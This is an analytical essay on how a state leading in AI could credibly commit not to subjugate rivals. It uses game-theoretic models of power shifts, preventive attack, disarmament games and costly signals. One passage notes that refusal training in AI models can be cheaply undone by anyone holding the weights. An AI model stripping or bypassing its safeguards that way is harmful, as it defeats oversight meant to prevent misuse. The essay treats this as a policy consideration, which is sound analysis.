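# Commitments that remove capability and commitments that change incentives in agreements on advanced AI

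## What is a commitment problem, and why would a leading AI state want to bind itself?

A commitment is a pledge to do something, or not to do it, in the future. It is credible if the other side believes it. Governments struggle to make credible commitments to each other because no court or police force above them can enforce their agreements. International relations scholars have written about this problem for decades, and researchers have more recently applied it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China are competing in AI, and their success depends largely on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. If one state pulls far ahead, its rivals may fear that it will use its lead to destroy or subjugate them. The leading state may want to convince them that it won't, but a promise alone may not be enough.

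### Why a rising state cannot simply promise to behave

The standard account of commitment problems comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon argued that because war destroys things both sides value, before any war there should be some division of the disputed goods that both would prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to agree on one. The first is that each may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and have reason to bluff about them. The second is a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal, but at least one will later have reason to break it and cannot convince the other that it won't.

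In a simple example of the problem, two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and whoever wins a war this year takes both prizes. One state is in decline and would win a war with probability 0.6 this year but only 0.1 next year. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year, fighting will be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the declining state, so the rising state can keep everything. (This follows Fearon's model, in which the rising state makes the demands and the other side accepts or fights.) The declining state attacks because war is worth 1.1 and peace is worth at most 1.

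Suppose war also costs the rising state 0.1, so that it expects 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting. A deal that gave the declining state 0.6 each year and the rising state 0.4 would leave them with totals of 1.2 and 0.8, and both would be better off than at war. The declining state still turns the deal down because it can foresee what the rising state will want to do next year.

The example involves neither malice nor error. In Fearon's model, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not an invasion next year. Fearon's illustration is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow. Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but everyone knew that a stronger Russia would be able to push and Austria-Hungary would have to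 give way, so the promise was hardly worth proposing. Fearon thinks this logic made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War on its own.

How large must the shift in power be? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition, and found that it covers several kinds of war that earlier work had treated separately. Bargaining breaks down when

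δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and the declining state could each get by fighting, B is the total value at stake from now on, and δ is the weight that both put on the next period relative to this one. The left side is how much the rising state's fighting position improves in one period, and the right side is what the two states together save by not fighting. Large, rapid shifts can therefore cause war even between states that agree on all the facts, while small or slow shifts allow a deal. If the declining state's odds in the example fell only from 0.6 to 0.5, its threat to fight next year would be worth 0.4 and peace could be worth up to 1.4, so it would have no reason to attack.

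Powell's condition is harder to meet than the one in the example. He assumes the rising state can promise its rival everything except what it could take by force, so it could leave the rival 0.2 next year, which is enough for peace. With a third year, war returns, because the rival will risk more to prevent the new balance of power the longer it would have to live under it. Attacking now is then worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.7 to the rival, while peace offers it at most 1 this year and 0.3 over the following two years.

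### Decisive strategic advantage

Some writers expect AI to produce such a shift, and expect it to be very large, very fast and permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power, and to keep that position indefinitely, a decisive strategic advantage. The capabilities that might provide this advantage remain speculative. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress is rapid enough.

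*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions that would have to hold for advanced AI to give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. First, military capability would have to increase suddenly. If it grew gradually, rivals could keep rough parity through their own projects, or could see what was coming and interfere. Second, the new capability would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities still has influence over world affairs.

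Most of the dispute is about nuclear deterrence. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without devastating retaliation, which no state has been able to do for decades. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the ways analysts think this could happen. AI might find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers for the attacker to destroy, or it might make a leak-proof missile defence possible.

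In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon himself contends that AI will deliver neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence against a nuclear power that has prepared for one. Such operations are enormously complex, and nobody can test them under real conditions. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, random movement, control systems isolated from outside networks, and other ways of delivering a warhead. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar case in an interview with Rodriguez about AI and nuclear weapons. They regard a cyberattack on the links between leaders and their weapons as the most plausible route, but even a 95% effective strike would not change the stakes, because an arsenal of 300 warheads would still have fifteen left.

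Very fast AI progress is the hardest case for this view, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that it could open dangerous periods before a rival adapts. They reply, in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, that armed forces take far longer to test a breakthrough and build it into their plans than engineers take to make it, and that a leader would have to stake everything on the belief that it worked. This seems right as far as it goes, because a government contemplating a disarming strike needs near certainty, which a better weapon can't fully provide when no one can rehearse its use. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can judge. They suggest that speculating about whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That is a reason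 to leave the question open, but it isn't evidence that such an advantage is possible.

### Would a rival really attack?

A preventive attack is made now to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. Against an AI programme, it could be a cyberattack, sabotage, or a missile strike on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman explain why even a nuclear-armed leader might not be safe from one. All-out war would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. But if the attacker thought a limited strike could wipe out the leader's advantage without escalating to all-out war, it might prefer that gamble to permanent insecurity.

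This reasoning requires the attacker to believe in the advantage, but the advantage need not be real. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, so fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were impossible. Rivals can find plenty in American politics to feed this fear. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Outsiders may also not distinguish American companies from the American state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers saw a private firm's success with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of state power.

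Still, the most systematic work on the question is fairly reassuring. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash built a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans at most cognitive work. They conclude, in the abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The attacker in that case would be the leader, so a promise of restraint that left the leader free to bomb a rival's data centres would not reduce this risk.

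Rendall and colleagues add further reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and politicians are inclined to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the programme. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, so either would risk catastrophe to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

In the worked example, these sceptics would put the damage war does to the declining state well above 0.1. If the damage were 0.3, attacking now would be worth only 0.9, so the state would accept the whole of this year's prize and nothing afterwards. But it may fear something worse than getting nothing. If it expects to be destroyed next year, the second year is worth less than zero, and even a very damaging war can look tolerable again. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States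 ran a real risk of nuclear war, and think states might run that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

So the risk is probably small now and could grow as more leaders take powerful AI seriously. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, saw a dilemma for people who advise governments, since explaining more clearly what the technology might do may also give someone more reason to attack.

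### What the leader gains by binding itself

A state that is ahead can respond to this danger by threatening retaliation, by making its AI industry hard to knock out, or by trying to make an attack seem unnecessary. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend the second approach to the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Patell and Guest focus on the third. They say the purpose of restraint is to benefit the United States, since a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging to it even if it won. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

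Fearon had already observed that a rising state can have an incentive to transfer away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. He saw the same logic in the old European diplomatic practice of compensation, in which great powers expected a rival that gained territory to let them make matching gains.

The example supports his argument. Suppose the rising state limits its own strength so that its rival's odds next year fall only to just above 0.2. The rival's threat to fight will then be worth a little over 0.1 and peace will be worth a little over 1.1, so the rival no longer gains by attacking. The rising state gives up all of this year's prize and about a tenth of next year's, but it still ends up with nearly 0.9, compared with 0.7 from war.

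Real rivals are also less certain than the one in the example, which makes them easier to reassure. Patell and Guest list what an adversary may doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would want to use that advantage to destroy anyone. Suppose the declining state thinks its odds next year may fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.6. If it can have the whole prize this year, it will attack only if it is more than 80% sure that its odds will fall. The leader therefore only has to reduce the rival's fear below the point at which war looks like the better bet, and perhaps only for as long as its lead lasts.

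Patell and Guest warn that once adversaries know a state can bind itself, they may press it for promises that go well beyond respect for their sovereignty.

The leader still needs a way to make its promise credible, and a declaration alone will not be enough, for the same reason that Russia's would not have been in 1914. It could make a capability-removing commitment, which takes away, at least for a time, some of its means of doing the forbidden thing, as the rising state did in the example when it held down its own future strength. Or it could make an incentive-changing commitment, in which it keeps the means but arranges to face a heavy penalty if it ever uses them. (Patell and Guest draw a similar line between guarantees that foreclose an action and signals that work through cost.) The leader has to decide which kind of commitment to put its effort into.

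## How does removing an option differ from raising its price?

A general who wants his troops to stand and fight can burn the bridge behind them or threaten to shoot anyone who retreats. Both measures discourage retreat, but a soldier who has only been threatened can still run and risk being shot. A leading AI state has a similar choice between giving up the means of subjugating its rivals and attaching a penalty to their use.

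In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling said that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He was mainly interested in how bargainers get their way. For example, an army that can't retreat is harder to push back. A state that wants to reassure a rival also binds itself, but it gives up its ability to attack rather than its ability to back down.

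Game theory allows a more exact definition. A game has players, a set of actions Aᵢ for each player i, and payoffs uᵢ, which are numbers showing how much player i values each possible outcome. A capability-removing commitment removes some action a from Aᵢ and leaves the payoffs of the remaining outcomes unchanged. An incentive-changing commitment leaves Aᵢ unchanged and subtracts a penalty m from uᵢ whenever player i chooses a.

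To know whether a player will choose a penalized action, a rival has to compare the penalty with what the player would gain from the action. If the action is no longer possible, the rival doesn't need to consider the gain.

### What players can achieve by deleting their own actions

In *Bilateral commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) studied two players who can each rule out some of their own actions but cannot sign a binding agreement. In the simplest version, both players simultaneously choose which actions to keep, then choose freely among those that remain. Neither player is punished for any choice, so any restraint has to come from the restrictions themselves. In some games, the players can reach an outcome that is better for them than every equilibrium of the original game (an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player would gain by deviating alone), though it still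 falls some way short of the best they could do. A 2006 version of the paper showed that the outcomes players can reach in this way are almost always inefficient.

The order of moves also matters, because a state that disarms first is exposed if the other does not follow. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) therefore has players take turns removing their own options. It begins with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If one player deletes Defect, the other has no reason to do the same and gets 4 by defecting, so neither player will go first.

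Deng and Conitzer then added a third action, called Painful. The game is the same for both players, so six combinations of actions cover every case.

| What the two players choose | What they get |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each |
| Both defect | 1 each |
| Both choose Painful | Nothing |
| One defects while the other cooperates | 4 for the defector, nothing for the cooperator |
| One chooses Painful while the other cooperates | Nothing for the player who chose Painful, 0.1 for the cooperator |
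| One chooses Painful while the other defects | 0.5 each |

Without disarmament, both players still defect and get 1. If the first player deletes Defect and the second keeps defecting, the first will choose Painful, and both will get 0.5. The second player therefore does better to delete Defect too, after which both prefer to cooperate and get 3. The first player can risk disarming before the second because it can still hurt a partner that doesn't reciprocate.

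The ordinary prisoner's dilemma can also be solved if players can give up an option gradually. Each player caps its probability of defecting and lowers that cap in steps. Deng and Conitzer suggest that the cap can also be read as a limit on the share of its resources that a player may put to a certain use. After every step there is a chance δ that disarmament ends and the players play whatever game is left. Neither player can plan to skip the last step, because neither can tell which step that will be.

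Each step must also be small enough that the other player doesn't gain more by stopping there and exploiting the gap. When δ is very small, a player can lower its cap to about a third of its previous level in one step. When δ is one half, it can lower the cap only to two thirds, and when δ is above two thirds nobody disarms at all. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) draws a parallel with promised payments, where a player that commits too much at once also becomes vulnerable. Bade and colleagues, however, found that spreading commitments over several rounds did not change what players could achieve. One difference is that their players know which round is the last.

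Governments can seldom remove a single action. Deng and Conitzer (2018), in *Disarmament Games with Resources*, point out that real disarmament removes a resource, such as a weapon, and with it every strategy that relies on that resource. In their example, two players have two weapons each. Using weapon x raises the user's payoff by 1 and lowers the opponent's by 2, while using weapon y only lowers the opponent's by 2. If nobody disarms, both use x and end up with −1. Both can get 0 instead if the first player gives up x, the second then gives up both weapons, and the first then gives up y. If the second player refused to disarm, the first would use y, leaving the second with at most −1.

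A data centre is a resource in this sense. It can train a model that designs drugs or one that looks for submarines, and a state that gives it up loses both uses. This is one reason removing capability tends to mean giving up a lot.

### What players can achieve by changing payoffs

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) studied players who keep all their actions but can promise each other payments that depend on what they do. In one of their examples, two people decide whether to contribute to something that benefits both. They get 2 each if both contribute and nothing if neither does. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. As in the prisoner's dilemma, neither contributes.

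Suppose each person now promises that, if they don't contribute, they will pay the other 3. Someone who free-rides on the other's contribution then ends up with 1 instead of 4, which is less than the 2 they would get by contributing. Contributing is also better when the other person does not contribute. Both therefore contribute and no money changes hands, although every action is still available.

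Players won't always make such helpful promises, though. Jackson and Wilkie found that each player tries to shape the game to its own advantage, and that side payments can spoil a game that already had an efficient equilibrium. Their model also assumes that a court can see what the players did and make them pay. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* suggests that this assumption matters a lot, because its model predicts that when offers are not binding, nobody will offer anything and conflict will always follow. In laboratory experiments, binding payments reduced conflict, although 30% of people who received a binding offer rejected it.

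States have no such court, so a government that wants to attach a penalty to its own bad behaviour needs another way to ensure that it would bear that penalty. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways in which leaders use costs to make themselves believed. They can tie their hands by creating a cost that they will bear only if they break their word. The usual example is audience costs, the penalty that voters, elites or other states impose on a leader who breaks a public commitment. Or they can sink costs by bearing them now, whatever they do later. Mobilising troops is the standard example, though an impure one, since it also improves a state's chances in a war.

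Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ in when the state pays and in whether the cost depends on what the state does later. Quek called the other two combinations instalment costs and reducible costs. Building a nuclear base in an allied country is a sunk cost, and running it for decades is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because a government pays for them now and recovers some of their value if it goes to war, when they reduce civilian deaths.

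Fearon and Quek wrote mostly about threats. Patell and Guest reversed the definitions to fit promises of restraint, and the AI examples in this table draw on their proposals.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
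| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money already spent on research into making AI models follow rules that protect sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | The bill for continuing that research in future years |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets deposited with a third party, which keeps them if the state breaks its promise |

Of these four kinds of signal, only tied hands and reducible costs change a state's incentives once it is dominant. Let V be what the leader would gain by subjugating its rival and m the cost of the signal. In Patell and Guest's models, a leader that has tied its hands gets V − m if it attacks and 0 if it does not, and a reducible cost leads to the same comparison. The leader pays a sunk or instalment cost whether or not it attacks, so it compares V − m with −m, and m does not affect its choice.

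Tying hands and reducible costs are therefore incentive-changing commitments in the strict sense. The rival can at best learn something about the leader's intentions from a sunk cost, and only if a peaceful leader would accept a higher cost than an aggressive one would. Quek also points out that a state's promise to keep paying instalment costs needs its own guarantee, unless the state has no way to stop paying.

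### Foreclosure guarantees

Patell and Guest call an action a foreclosure guarantee if it would make it impossible, or at least extremely difficult, for the leader to threaten a rival's survival later. In the comparison above, such a guarantee removes the branch in which the leader attacks, along with V. A rival that trusts the guarantee doesn't need to know what the leader wants or who will be in charge of it in ten years.

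The AI version could take two forms. The leader might make sure its AI systems lack the dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design revolutionary weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Or the systems might have those abilities but refuse to use them, even when their own government asks.

The rival's doubts would then be about facts instead of motives. It would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about are limited in this way and that the leader is hiding no others. Patell and Guest think both are hard to verify. The guarantee would also have to be very broad, since an AI system that is merely good at science could help invent a weapon that works without AI. A limited system might also help build a successor without those limits.

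### Two repairs of the worked example

In the two-year example, war is worth 1.1 to the declining state and peace at most 1. To keep the peace, the rising state has to find a believable way of giving it another 0.1. (Suppose that a state that is indifferent between war and peace chooses peace.)

One solution is for the rising state to promise its rival a tenth of next year's prize and to face a penalty if it breaks the promise. Breaking it would gain the rising state 0.1, so a penalty of at least 0.1 is enough to deter it. The rival gets 1.1 in total and the rising state gets 0.9. The rising state keeps its promise, so it never incurs the penalty.

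In the other solution, suggested by Fearon's argument, the rising state gives up enough power to keep its rival's odds of winning next year at 0.2 or more. If those odds were exactly 0.2 and the rising state still demanded everything, the rival would fight, and the rising state would expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. It does better to leave the rival 0.1 of the prize and keep 0.9.

Both repairs lead to the same division of the prizes, but different parties enforce it. The rival can't impose the penalty itself, because by next year its chance of winning a war will have fallen to 0.1 and fighting will be worth nothing to it. The penalty has to come from voters, other countries or an arrangement the two states made in advance. If the rising state gives up power instead, the rival can enforce the deal by being ready to fight. But giving up power also weakens the rising state against everyone else, which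 a penalty would not do.

In practice, "removing an option" usually means removing what would make the option succeed. Under the second repair, the rising state can still make a greedy demand, but it has lost the extra strength that would have let it obtain what it demanded.

### Is removal just another kind of price?

A sceptic might say that there is only one kind of commitment. A state that scraps its chips can buy more, and a state that deletes an AI model can train another. On this view, removing a capability only imposes a cost and a delay on a state that later changes its mind.

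The game theorists' wording supports the sceptic. Bade and colleagues describe their players' commitments as "either physically impossible or too costly" to break, and one of their examples is a candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage. That candidate could still raise taxes and face the voters. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, define disarmament as a commitment not to play certain actions, and say that reputation or the courts could enforce it. Patell and Guest themselves remark that one can see foreclosure guarantees as very strong versions of tying hands.

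If a penalty makes an action always worse than some alternative, no sensible player will choose it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume, as game theorists often do, that players act the same way whether or not such an action is available. Under that assumption, a large enough penalty has the same effect as removing the option.

Suppose the rising state in the worked example has given up enough power to hold its rival's odds at 0.2, but can rebuild in secret at a cost of R. The rival won't notice until its odds have fallen to 0.1. The rising state can then take the whole prize, so rebuilding is worth 1 − R to it and restraint is worth 0.9. It will keep its commitment only if R is at least 0.1, the same size as the penalty in the first repair. In this case the sceptic is right that removing the option only raises its price.

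Now suppose that rebuilding takes months and the rival can see it happening. The rival can expect 0.1 if it attacks while its odds are still 0.2, and nothing if it waits, so it attacks. The rising state would then expect 0.7 − R, which is less than 0.9 even if rebuilding costs nothing. A visible delay therefore deters the rising state whatever rebuilding costs, because it gives the rival a chance to respond before it is too late.

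A visible delay is useful only if somebody can act on it. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) analyses a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which players score points by disbanding their military units, and examines when they can all safely do so. If everyone waits until the last moment, nobody has time to rebuild, but the players score very little. They score more by disbanding earlier, but then one of them could rebuild and seize territory that the others have left empty. Early disarmament is stable only if the others can jointly punish a player who rebuilds. If they can't, knowing that someone has started to rebuild doesn't help them.

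The sceptic is right that removing an option and penalising it differ by degree, but they differ on other scales as well as cost.

### Three things to measure

This suggests asking of any commitment, whatever its name, how long the state would need to regain what it gave up, how much rebuilding would cost, and how visible rebuilding would be. A breakout is a secret or sudden breach meant to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. Rebuilding time and visibility together determine the response window, which is the time the other side has to act between noticing a breakout and the point when it is too late. If rebuilding takes eighteen months and rivals notice after six, they have a year. Whether that is enough depends on how they plan to respond. Sanctions may take longer than a year to hurt, while a military strike could take much less time to prepare.

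A bare promise not to attack has a rebuild time of zero, because the state has given nothing up. Deleting an AI model removes a capability in name only if the government has kept a copy, even though deletion looks like a much stronger commitment. The rebuild time is still close to zero, the cost is trivial and nobody outside would see the model being restored.

Some proposals fall between the two kinds, such as an AI system that has dangerous abilities but refuses to use them. The refusal seems to take an option away from the system's government, but Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) can cheaply undo the usual methods of teaching it to refuse. The leading state would have the weights of its own models, so a refusal is only a small and largely invisible obstacle for it. It may be a serious obstacle for an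 official who wants to misuse the system but has no access to the weights.

Assets held by a third party can change incentives and remove capability at the same time. If the leader deposits money, it stands to lose only the money, but if it keeps some of its AI chips in another country and uses them remotely, it stands to lose computing power that it might need for the attack it has promised not to make.

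Patell and Guest also describe automatic degradation, in which some of the leader's own weapons, AI systems or data centres would lock or destroy themselves if there were evidence that the leader had struck first. This counts as a penalty because the leader could still strike, but the penalty would be a loss of capability. Its severity would depend partly on how long the leader took to restore what it had lost. A lock that the leader could reverse within a week would hardly matter to a government that expected to win in a day.

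## Do reputation, audience costs and trade losses bind a state that has pulled far ahead?

When a government breaks its word, allies usually rely on it less, trading partners look for alternatives and voters may turn against it. A leading AI state that promised not to subjugate its rivals would face these penalties only after it had become far more powerful than when it made the promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Penalties that look large today may look small to a state that has become much more powerful than everyone who could impose them.

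### The leader's promise and the rival's choice

Patell and Guest analyse the problem with a game between a leader and a rival.

1. Chance determines whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive leader would gain V_D by dominating its rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The leader knows its own type, but the rival knows only the probability π that the leader is restrained.
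2. The leader chooses the size of its signal, m.
3. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. A war costs each side c and ends the game.
4. If the rival has waited, the leader acquires a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is more than a war would have cost. If it doesn't, both sides get 0.

Suppose the leader ties its hands, so that m is a penalty it incurs only if it dominates its rival. The game is easiest to solve backwards. At the last step, an aggressive leader gets V_D − m by dominating and 0 by holding back, so it holds back only if m is at least V_D. If domination is worth 10 to it, a penalty of 10 is enough. With a penalty of 9, it still gains 1 by dominating, so it dominates, as it would with no penalty.

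The rival can work this out in advance, so if the penalty is large enough, it can safely wait without knowing which type of leader it faces. If the penalty is too small, both types make the promise, because an aggressive leader also wants to avoid a war and loses nothing by promising. The rival then has only its original guess about the leader's type to go on. It waits only if (1 − π)V_B ≤ c, where 1 − π is the chance that the leader is aggressive, V_B is the rival's loss from domination and c is its loss from war. If it would lose 1 from a war and 5 from domination, it attacks when it thinks the chance of an aggressive leader is above 20%.

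*On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (Fuerst 2010) reaches a similar result with a bargaining model. Political promises can avert an attack, but only by reducing the rising state's temptation to break them, since they give no information about how strong it will become. The penalty for breaking a promise must cover the amount by which the possible power shift exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If those costs are 0.1 and 0.2 of the value in dispute, a state whose chance of winning a war could rise by 0.3 needs no penalty, but one whose chance could rise by 0.8 needs a penalty worth half that value.

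Fuerst is fairly optimistic about such promises. One example is the treaty Germany signed in November 1990, six weeks after reunification, to confirm its border with Poland. But Fuerst's model assumes that an audience can still punish the rising state after power has shifted. That was a safe assumption about Germany in 1990, but it is in doubt for a state with a decisive advantage.

### Why expensive gestures prove little

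The leader could instead make a large sacrifice at the outset, which might show its rival that it is sincere but would not restrain it later. In Patell and Guest's game, a restrained leader will sacrifice at most c, the amount it would lose in the war it hopes to avoid. An aggressive leader will sacrifice up to V_D + c, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate its rival. If the loss from war is 1 and domination is worth 10, these limits are 1 and 11. Any sacrifice large enough to deter an aggressive leader would therefore also deter a restrained one.

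In other settings, an upfront fee does separate reliable states from unreliable ones. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, modelled a state that pays a fee to join an institution, which will later punish it if it cheats. Suppose that cooperation is worth 5 to a reliable state, while an unreliable one would net 3 after cheating and being punished. An entry fee of 4 keeps out only the unreliable state. The fee works because the reliable state gains more from membership, whereas in the AI game the aggressive leader gains more from being trusted.

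*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* presents a theory in which costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. It applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War, but the Soviet Union was not about to overtake everyone else. Fuerst argues that when power is shifting, the states that expect to gain most are also the most eager to reassure.

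### Why rivals discount good behaviour

Good behaviour is a costly signal too, since a state that behaves well passes up things it could have taken. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why others give a rising state little credit for it. While the state is still fairly weak, it will cooperate even if its aims are hostile, because stronger countries can punish it and hostile behaviour might provoke others into stopping its rise. Others can take its threats more seriously, because a state that is willing to fight over something now will be more willing when it is stronger.

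Yoder adds that reassuring gestures are often dangerous even for a peaceful state, because a country that cuts its forces to calm one rival becomes more exposed to others. It may therefore offer only small gestures, which a hostile state can easily copy. Yoder also argues that rivals may be unable to tell what goal an action serves. China's claims in the South China Sea might reflect an interest in natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States has much more reason to worry about some of these than others. A large AI programme is at least as ambiguous, because a government that wants domination can always say that it wants economic growth.

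Rivals may also not know how patient the state is. Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, points out that they then can't tell how much it gives up by behaving well. Kaiser Wilhelm II had decided by 1890 that Germany should acquire colonies and build a fleet to challenge Britain's, but his government hid these aims until 1897 and stayed on good terms with London. Haynes thinks it dropped the pretence partly because the rise of the Social Democrats at home made the Kaiser want quick successes abroad.

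In Haynes's model, impatience can make signals more credible, because an impatient state is less willing to make the short-term sacrifices that pretending requires. Fast AI progress would reduce those sacrifices. Wilhelm's government kept up its pretence for seven years, but a leading state that expected to be dominant in two years would have to behave well only until then, so its good behaviour would be weaker evidence of its intentions.

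### What if the leader's intentions change?

A rival that trusts the present leader may still worry about the next one, or about how the prospect of dominance will change the present one. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They suppose that a restrained leader turns aggressive with probability p before the last step of the game. A rival that waits then expects to lose pV_B, so they conclude that it will wait only if p is at most c/V_B. With c = 1 and V_B = 5, as before, the rival would tolerate up to a 20% chance of such a change.

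This conclusion does not follow in the case to which they apply it, the equilibrium in which both types of leader tie their hands and neither dominates the rival. That equilibrium exists only if m is at least V_D, which means that even an aggressive leader holds back. A restrained leader that turned aggressive would face the same penalty and also hold back, so the rival would lose nothing. Their calculation also assumes that the rival starts out certain the leader is restrained. But both types make the promise in this equilibrium, so the rival would still rely on its original estimate, π.

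A change of intentions is dangerous if it raises the value of domination above the penalty. A new government might value domination at 15 when the penalty is 12. In that case, p should be the probability that some future government will value domination at more than m, and the rival's limit of c/V_B applies to that probability. A larger penalty then protects the rival against a wider range of future governments. Patell and Guest allow for something like this when they say one could model the leader's incentives, and not only its type, as changing over time.

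The danger is also real if the rival was relying on what it had learned about the leader. Patell and Guest find one situation in which tying hands does reveal the leader's type. An aggressive leader may expect to lose r if it leaves its rival alone, for instance because the rival might then build its own powerful AI. Suppose r is 3, war brings a loss of 1, domination is worth 10 and the penalty for breaking the promise is 12. An aggressive leader that promised would get −2 by breaking its promise and −3 by keeping it, so it would rather refuse to promise and fight at once, for −1. Only a restrained leader would promise, so a rival that sees a promise learns that it can wait.

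If that leader later turns aggressive, it can no longer choose the early war. Keeping its promise is now worth −3 and breaking it is worth −2, so it breaks the promise. A penalty of 14 would have stopped it by lowering the value of breaking the promise to −4. The rival's information about the leader was accurate at the time, but only a large enough penalty could have protected the rival after the leader changed.

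Two of Patell and Guest's proposals address this kind of doubt. The United States could appoint people with long records of respecting other countries' sovereignty to senior military and political posts, and it could keep talking to its rivals so that they see fresh evidence of its aims. Both would give rivals better information, but Patell and Guest admit that nobody has held so much power before, so a person's past conduct may be a poor guide.

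### Why a reputation loses its value

A reputation is valuable to a state because other countries can reward or punish it many times over. Suppose a leader gains G once by breaking a promise, after which others can impose a loss of L on it every year. Let d be the weight the leader puts on next year relative to this year. Its future losses add up to

dL + d²L + d³L + … = [d/(1 − d)] × L

and it keeps the promise only if G is no larger than this sum. With d = 0.9, the sum is nine times L. If others can impose a loss of 2 a year, they can deter any gain up to 18. If they can impose only 0.5, they can deter gains up to 4.5. A leader that could gain 10 would keep its word in the first case and break it in the second, even though it is equally patient in both.

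A state that pulls far ahead is likely to move from the first case towards the second. Patell and Guest note that governments normally hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which works only if they will have later chances to punish a breach. A dominant state may have removed those chances or may no longer care about the punishment. The gain from breaking the promise may also grow as L falls. A rival deciding whether to attack has to consider what L will be once the leader is dominant, because twenty years of kept promises mainly show that the leader kept its word while L was high.

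Patience usually helps people to cooperate, but it helps much less if the gains from domination are permanent, because a more patient leader gives more weight to those gains as well as to future punishment. If domination brings the leader g every year from now on, the gains are worth g/(1 − d) in total. Given the same future losses, the leader holds back only if g is at most d × L. With d = 0.9, others would have to impose a loss of at least 1.11 a year to offset an advantage worth 1 a year, for as long as the advantage lasted.

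States sometimes break their commitments even when they will have to keep dealing with the countries they let down. Martin cites research showing that members break about 25% of alliance commitments in wartime, and describes international institutions as weak commitments. The penalties these institutions impose restrain only states that value cooperation highly.

### Voters, allies and trading partners

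Unlike foreign audiences, voters can remove a government no matter how powerful their country has become abroad, so the penalty they can impose need not shrink as the country's lead grows.

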